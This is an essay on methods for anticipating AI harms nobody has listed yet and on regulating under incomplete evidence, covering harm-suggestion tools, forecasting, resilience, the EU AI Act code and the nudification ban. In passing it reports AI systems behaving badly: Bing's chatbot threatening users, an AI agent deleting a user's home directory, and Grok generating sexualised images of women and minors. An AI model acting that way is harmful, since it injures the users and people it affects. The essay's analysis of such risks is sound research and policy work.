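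If grief is on the list, the second stage may show how little the managers know about it. Usage charts show them how many hours people spend chatting, but not whether someone is practising Spanish or talking to their only friend. Users may have told customer-service staff how they feel, but perhaps nobody tells the managers.

At the third stage, the analyst goes through the command "withdraw the chatbot":

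| How the command could be unsafe | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The company keeps the chatbot running after learning that it encourages self-harm. |
| Somebody gives it | Users lose a companion they depend on. |
| Wrong time or order | The chatbot disappears before users hear about it or can save their conversations. |
| Wrong duration | The company restores the chatbot after protests and later withdraws it again, so users lose it twice. |

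OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, which it replaced in August 2025, soon restored and later retired, resembled the last row.

At the fourth stage, the analyst asks why a sensible manager would make one of these mistakes. One possible reason is that only 2% of customers still use the chatbot, which seems like very few if the manager doesn't know that they are the customers most attached to it.

A fishbone diagram of the same plan would begin with "users grieve after the withdrawal" as the head. The bones might include advertising that presented the chatbot as a partner, its memory for personal details, the lack of notice, and users who have nobody else to talk to. The diagram would be a good guide to what the company could change, but the analyst would need to know about the grief before drawing it. An analyst who instead started from a business problem, "customers cancel all their subscriptions",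 might reach grief as one of the causes, especially after asking some customers why they left.

Evidence of this harm was available well before August 2025. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role-play, and many users wrote online that their companion had changed and that they were grieving. So in 2025 the harm was what Wisakanto and colleagues call an "unknown known", a risk that people understand, at least implicitly, but the assessors don't know about. Users and forum moderators could have explained it quickly, though an engineer who had never used a companion app probably could not have.

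A HAZID session would depend just as much on who attended. If someone from customer service were there, asking "What if we switch it off overnight?" would probably be enough to identify the grief. A red team would probably miss it, however open-ended its instructions, because testers probe a running model and the grief begins when the model is switched off.

### Tools that suggest harms

If the right people are not consulted, a language model might supply some of what they know. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a tool that starts from a short description of a planned AI system. It draws up a grid with a row for each group of people affected and a column for each way the system might go wrong, such as wrongly rejecting or accepting someone. For each cell, it writes the beginning of a story that casts the reader as, for example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by the software.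 Crowd workers and a language model, GPT-3, then complete the story with a possible harm.

The researchers tried the tool on five systems, for hiring, lending, moderating online content, monitoring staff messages and diagnosing disease. It produced 4,113 descriptions of harm. The 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 described similar numbers of distinct harms but significantly different kinds, and their combined set was more varied than either set alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI reviewed the results and said they had found meaningful harms they would not have thought of themselves.

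They also pointed out that users of the tool have to review harms instead of thinking them up. The study's output averages more than 800 descriptions per system, and reading those at half a minute each would take nearly seven hours. The grid can also miss harms because the user chooses its columns in advance. The study's columns were about wrong predictions. Withdrawing a companion chatbot isn't a prediction, so the resulting grief would not appear unless somebody had thought to add a column for switching the system off.

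*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for people who are still writing the instructions for an AI application. It shows them news reports of related incidents from the AI Incident Database, and a language model suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. Users can edit the suggestions and add their own.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people they recruited at Google. Each participant first had up to ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Next, 14 used Farsight to think about software that detects toxic text, 14 used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harm with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

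| Tool used in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

This is fairly good evidence that the tool changed how people thought, because they no longer had it in front of them when they wrote the final list. Most had concentrated on how the software might malfunction, but after using the tool, more of them thought about who would use the software and for what. The guide had some of the same effect on their thinking but did not lengthen their lists, perhaps because three participants found fewer harms after working through it. The researchers suspect that the guide tired them.

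It is unclear whether the longer lists were also better. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored all 989 harms for likelihood and severity. The average scores didn't change significantly with any of the tools, which Wang and colleagues interpret as steady quality. But the raters agreed little more often than they would by chance. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores this noisy could easily hide a real improvement or decline.

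Some participants complained that the incidents Farsight showed them were not very relevant. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) focus on this problem in *RiskLens*. They collected 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. Their program scores how relevant each incident is to a product by comparing their descriptions and eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it suggested a case in which users of Character.AI could see other people's private conversations, whereas a search that compared only the wording of the descriptions suggested a dispute over how Adobe had trained its image generator.

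The researchers had GPT-4o judge which of the two methods had found the more relevant incident. It chose RiskLens's incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) when the products were newer than any in the training data. Tang and colleagues then added 13 features that users had suggested, such as whether the affected people were vulnerable, and revised the judging criteria to match. The new version won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%).

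These percentages are less impressive than they look because GPT-4o also provided the 50,000 relevance ratings from which RiskLens learned. A high score therefore partly shows that RiskLens had learned what GPT-4o rates highly. One author checked 50 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, but the check was small and not independent. The rise to 91.4% is hard to interpret because the criteria changed along with the program.

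In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so they might have rated a second attempt just as highly without the tool, and Tang and colleagues do not credit the improvement to RiskLens.

RiskLens can show a company harms that are new to its own product, but only if they have already happened somewhere. Suggestions from language models have a similar limit, although a model can combine ideas from its training data in new ways. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that such suggestions may also reflect biases in that data. If most people who write about AI live in rich countries, a model will probably suggest more harms that occur there.

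### Have they found harms that later occurred?

None of the three evaluations tested this. Buçinca and colleagues examined whether the harms made sense and were varied, Wang and colleagues counted and rated them, and Tang and colleagues measured relevance. In the test of RiskLens on newer products, GPT-4o judged whether an old incident suited a new product, but nobody checked whether the product went on to cause anything similar.

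STPA has slightly better evidence from outside these tools. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, analysed the reliability of the company's services. They found defects and concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, they made this judgement after the incidents, when it was easier to see which defects had mattered, and the pilot covered service failures, which engineers already knew to worry about.

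Horizon scanning has a more direct test, though in a different field. In 2009 William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, and colleagues chose 15 emerging issues that they thought might affect the natural world. In *Ten Years On* (2019), they judged that five of these, including microplastic pollution, had become widely important. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. This is a respectable record, even allowing for the fact that they assessed it themselves, but it doesn't show how many important issues they missed.

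Researchers could run a similar test on the AI tools. They would have a tool list possible harms for several hundred products, seal the lists, and two years later count how many listed harms had occurred and how many unlisted ones had. They would need both counts, because a tool that listed 10,000 harms for every product would miss very few but be useless. Testing old products would be quicker, but the language model's training data would have to end before the harms occurred. Otherwise the model might be repeating reports of the harms rather than predicting them.

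### Answering a question and thinking of it

AI has recently become very good at forecasting, a related task. The website Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the people led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

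In both teams, the forecasters answered questions that somebody else had written. Suppose that in early August 2025 someone had asked, "Will OpenAI restore GPT-4o within two weeks of replacing it?" A good forecaster could have estimated a sensible probability from users' reactions to earlier changes. But someone would probably not have written the question unless they already suspected that many users would be upset. The Metaculus score does not measure the ability to form that suspicion, because it covers only questions that someone has written. The Delphi panel's probabilities have the same limit, since its experts rated 24 risks that other people had named.

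Good forecasting could still make the search for unlisted harms more practical. Human experts would take months to assess 10,000 suggestions from a tool like AHA!, but AI forecasters could sort them quickly and pass on the most worrying. Somebody would first have to turn each suggestion into a question with a date and a clear way to settle the answer. That is easy for "Will a court order the company to pay damages by 2028?" and much harder for "Will users become lonelier?", so the sorting would tend to favour sudden, visible harms over slow ones, as incident databases do.

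### What remains unresolved

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reviews each stage of managing risk from advanced AI, and lists five unresolved questions about identifying it:

- How can companies take account of the way people use a model and the product that contains it, as well as what the model can do?
- How can they find risks that come from complex interactions, or that nobody yet knows about?
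- How can they identify events that have never happened, when incident databases are unrepresentative and cover only the past?
- How can they judge whether safeguards work, when many of the safeguards are new?
- How can they anticipate consequences early, when many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their own products?

Ziosi and colleagues regard the first of these mainly as a failure to apply existing knowledge. Many companies' safety frameworks focus more on dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, than on how a product reaches its users. A company could correct this now, for example by including customer-service staff in its reviews. The second and third are harder, because established methods were developed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions.

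There is also little evidence about which method a company should choose. The studies of AI tools compared Farsight with a written guide, RiskLens with a simple text search, and crowd workers with GPT-3. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but based this on applying it to a single published scenario. None of these studies had separate teams apply STPA, HAZID and open-ended red teaming to the same AI product, then compared their lists with the harms that later occurred. Such a trial would take years, and a company would have to let outsiders publish the harms it had been warned about.

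## What should be decided when the list is known to be incomplete?

Testing the methods for finding unlisted harms fairly would take years. In the meantime, governments and companies have to make decisions using lists they know are incomplete.

Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may lock in a measure that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that a premature rule can become entrenched as well as the technology.

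### A decision with numbers

Suppose a new kind of bank fraud has a 20% chance of becoming common, and would then cost €100 million. A regulator can prevent it completely by making banks call customers back before large transfers, which costs €10 million. If the regulator waits, it will find out whether the fraud becomes common and can save the €10 million if it doesn't. But acting late also costs €10 million, and by then some customers will have lost their savings.

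| Average cost in € million | If late action prevents half the harm | If late action prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, act if necessary | 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 12 | 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway | 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 | 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 |
| Never act | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 20 |

Acting now and waiting lead to equal losses when late action prevents 60% of the harm. Acting now is better below that level, and waiting is better above it. For example, acting now leads to a loss of 10, while waiting leads to a loss of 12 if late action prevents half the harm and 6 if it prevents 80%.

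Waiting is better than acting now only if somebody learns something in the meantime. As the third row shows, a regulator that waits without collecting any information does worse than one that acts at once, even if late action prevents 80% of the harm.

The choice also depends on how well early action works. If the calls stopped only 80% of the fraud, acting now would cost 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, and the regulator would do better to wait even if late action prevented only half the harm. In that case, early action would have to prevent at least 90% of the fraud to be the better choice.

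This arithmetic can't be done for an unlisted harm, because there is no probability or cost to enter. The regulator could correctly estimate "a 20% chance of something nobody has thought of" and still not know what to buy. Nobody would think of calling customers back to stop a fraud they hadn't imagined. Decisions about unlisted harms therefore have to be about general policy, such as how much evidence to require before acting and how much to spend on preparing for surprises.

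### Demanding strong evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. He wrote that his approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him along with others who took a similar view. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, if a recipe for poison is already easy to find online, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger, so a law against the chatbot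 would prevent little harm.

There is a good case for this position. Laws are hard to repeal, and the fears about AI in the 2024 elections show that experts can collectively overestimate a risk. Its more careful defenders also limit what they ask for. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, required a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy".

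Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure, so they have done more to remove openly hostile statements from language models than to remove subtler prejudices. Most researchers also come from a few countries and may overlook forms of unfairness that matter elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986.

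Demanding strong evidence works worst for unlisted harms, because nobody gathers evidence about harms that nobody has thought of. Bommasani and his co-authors proposed, as a first milestone, a taxonomy that would "ensure important risks are well-represented". Casper and colleagues think the MIT AI Risk Repository already meets this goal, if anything can. But nobody can tell whether such a taxonomy has missed something important, so a government that waited to be sure it was complete might never act.

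### Regulating to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues would start with rules that generate information. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to put nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

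They list 15 such measures. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, let outsiders assess the risks, monitor how people use the systems after release, and report serious incidents. None of these measures depends on knowing in advance which harms to look for. In the bank example, they would let the regulator learn while it waits.

Much of the paper's case against delay is historical. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these statements beside one from a 2024 letter about AI by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and ask the reader to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British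 American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

These cases show that an industry can use doubt to protect itself, but they are an imperfect guide to unlisted harms. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, while for an unlisted harm there is no evidence yet to dispute. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and a sample that included false alarms would make caution about new rules look more reasonable.

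Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their 15 measures. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures. This is reasonable for those companies, but we can't infer much from it about the burden on others, and the paper doesn't estimate the costs. The second objection is that the information could lead to stricter laws later. They seem right to answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democratic society doesn't need protection from such information.

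The quality of what companies write down is a harder problem. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies about the risk of engineers describing design flaws in emails, which an opposing lawyer could later show to a jury. They conclude that documentation must be compulsory, and that courts should be able to compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. But compulsory documents can be uninformative, like Microsoft's warning to investors that its algorithms "may be flawed". A rule that required the number of complaints of each kind, and samples of complaints that fitted no category, would be harder to satisfy with a vague sentence.

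The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in either. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

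### Building general resilience

In November 2026, Bommasani joined Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in arguing for a broad range of defences against AI risks. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, neither making each model safe nor keeping models away from dangerous people will be enough.

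*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case, and sorts protective measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it, and those that remedy the damage. To counter voice-cloning fraud, a law could forbid companies to clone a voice without its owner's consent, and banks could call customers back and refund those who still lose money. The refund needs the least foresight, because it helps the victim however the criminal stole the money. Unemployment benefit likewise supports a translator whether software or a foreign competitor took the work, and a backup would have restored the files of the Reddit user whose AI agent deleted their home directory.

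General measures also make some expected-loss calculations possible again. Suppose a measure costs €10 million and reduces every loss by 5%. It pays for itself if expected losses total more than €200 million, the equivalent of ten harms like the bank fraud, each with an expected loss of €20 million (0.2 × €100 million). A government can add up the expected losses from the harms on its list. If they already come to €200 million, the protection against unlisted harms costs nothing extra.

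The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a critic who finds AI's economic effects ordinary so far but expects models to quickly become dangerous in many new areas. The critic thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies can release. The essay sets out the drawbacks of such measures and proposes ways to build resilience instead. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is a serious problem for its own position. A government gets little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen, so spare hospital beds and backup systems are easy to cut when budgets are tight.

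*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology has. If so, experience of recovering from ordinary disasters may not help much. Resilience works only if people can recover, so it is a poor defence against irreversible harms, such as a small group gaining lasting control over everyone else.

### Keeping decisions easy to correct

Collingridge advised assuming that some decisions will be wrong and choosing those that are easy to reverse. A planner who doubts a forecast of electricity demand should prefer several small power stations, which take a few years each to build, to one large station that takes ten. For AI, the same reasoning supports releasing a model to a few thousand people first, writing laws with fixed dates for review, and keeping an old model available for a while after its replacement comes out. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o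 within days of withdrawing it because the company still had the model and the computers to run it.

This advice changes the calculation in the bank example. If the regulator can make late action prevent 80% of the harm instead of half, the cost of its best option falls from €10 million (acting now) to €6 million (waiting). It should therefore be willing to pay up to €4 million for that improvement.

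Preferring decisions that can be reversed has drawbacks. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot be undone, because people who have downloaded them can keep them. But publishing them also lets outside researchers study the model closely and lets small companies use it without anyone's permission. A blanket rule against irreversible releases would prevent those benefits.

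Laws that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment added two prohibitions but postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the system. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment also weakened or complicated safeguards, including those on testing AI in real-world conditions. But a company struggling to meet the original deadlines could describe the delay as correcting a mistake.

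### Do possible harms distract from present ones?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann would object to much of this effort. In *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, he criticised the common habit of turning a remote possibility into an urgent problem. For example, a writer remarks that implants might one day improve people's brains, then insists that society must decide now who should have them. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce, so spending it on imaginary problems leaves less for real ones.

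The history of deepfakes partly supports his view. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues paid more attention to possible fake videos of politicians than to the sexual deepfakes that were already spreading.

Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of objection in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), arguing that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave society unprepared for those that came true. There is also some evidence that concern is less scarce than Nordmann supposed. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

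That result concerns what members of the public say in a survey. But a regulator with 20 staff has to choose what they work on, so Nordmann's point still holds there. It applies most to detailed preparation for one imagined event, and much less to incident reporting or refunds for fraud victims, which help people who are being harmed now and don't require speculation.

### The EU's code of practice

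The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in the Act means large-scale dangers, including sudden ones, to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to do this. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it is obeying the law.

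The code names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company must then look for other risks by considering what its model could do to public health, public security, fundamental rights and so on, and list those it finds. It must take account of published research, past incidents with similar models, and any information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic, writes scenarios for how each could come about, and tests the model. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The company reports the results to the AI Office.

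This is a clear improvement on a fixed list, because a company can't meet its obligations just by assessing the four listed risks. But the company itself judges what the search has found. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated concentration of power the third most severe AI risk, yet it isn't among the code's four risks. A large AI company has little reason to name its own power as a danger. A developer that thought of users' grief over a discontinued AI companion could also reasonably decide that the harm was too small to count as systemic.

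Companies may not know how to search for risks well, either. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The AI Office can now at least challenge a poor search, since it and the national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

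### Companies' own frameworks

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. A typical framework names a few dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research. Google DeepMind covered all of these and added harmful manipulation.

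OpenAI's framework also sets criteria for adding a danger to its list. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These tests make sense for a system of thresholds, because engineers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a line they cannot measure. But the tests exclude the harms that catalogues are most likely to miss. A slow loss of skills would fail the test for suddenness unless it was also irreversible, and nobody can measure a danger that has not been named. OpenAI kept a second list of abilities that might become severe dangers but did not yet meet all the tests, which helps with risks the company already suspects. It would have to notice any other problem in some other part of its work.

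### Duties to report incidents

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU had a law requiring developers of advanced AI to report substantial incidents. Brazil had proposed one. Canada, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States had none at national level. The EU's code later set reporting deadlines, which run from when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

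| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report such incidents too.

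Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps in news-based databases, since a company may know of a death that no journalist has connected with its product. They would do less to reveal unfamiliar harms. A two-day deadline doesn't help if a company takes two months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, and that tip probably wouldn't have counted as serious. Regular reports on how people use a system, also among the 15 measures Casper and colleagues propose, are a better way to find new harms because nobody has to decide first that an incident has occurred.

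### A ban that came after the harm

The recent history of "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked or sexual image, shows how long it can take to fill a gap in a legal list. The AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but not nudification. It relied on labels for deepfakes, though labelling a picture as AI-made does little to comfort a woman whose colleagues have all seen it.

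By 2019, most of the deepfakes Deeptrace counted were sexual, so lawmakers could have known about the problem. Nudification was missing from the Act's prohibitions because legislators underestimated a familiar harm.

They changed their minds after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* reports that users had Grok replace women's clothes with bikinis and, in some cases, make sexualised images of minors. The images spread widely around New Year's Eve 2025, and Musk's company xAI added restrictions in mid-January. On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

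It was unclear whether existing EU law allowed one. Britain could move faster because it had a suitable law ready. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that in mid-January the British government brought forward part of an existing act that made creating such deepfakes a crime.

The EU was lucky with its timing. The Commission had proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act on 19 November 2025, so the Parliament could add a ban to a bill already under discussion. It did so in March 2026, by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached agreement on 7 May. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July. It came into force three days later, and the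 ban applied from 2 December.

That was about eleven months after the images spread, which is quick by the EU's standards. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) calls the process a sprint. EDRi argues that the legislators rushed the bans and bypassed Article 112 of the Act, which already had a procedure for such changes. Under the Act, the Commission is supposed to review the list of prohibitions every year. A serious review in 2025 might have identified nudification before the scandal, but the Parliament and the member states would still have had to pass an amendment.

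*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the new text, which covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A second prohibition covers material showing child sexual abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps.

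Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

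The first day is too early to judge a ban, and at least one site seemed to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The test also could not prove that anyone had broken the law, because the law protects identifiable people and the person in the picture was invented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with pictures donated by real people.

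Researchers had pointed out further gaps before the ban applied. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including about one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 50 included eight members, all women, who had manipulated sexual images online at the time, and 22 who appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait. In October 2026 Shultz and colleagues asked the EU to extend its rules to gateway sites and to the misuse of models with published weights. Two months later, Mantzarlis found at least two nudification sites sending photographs to what they labelled as Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download.
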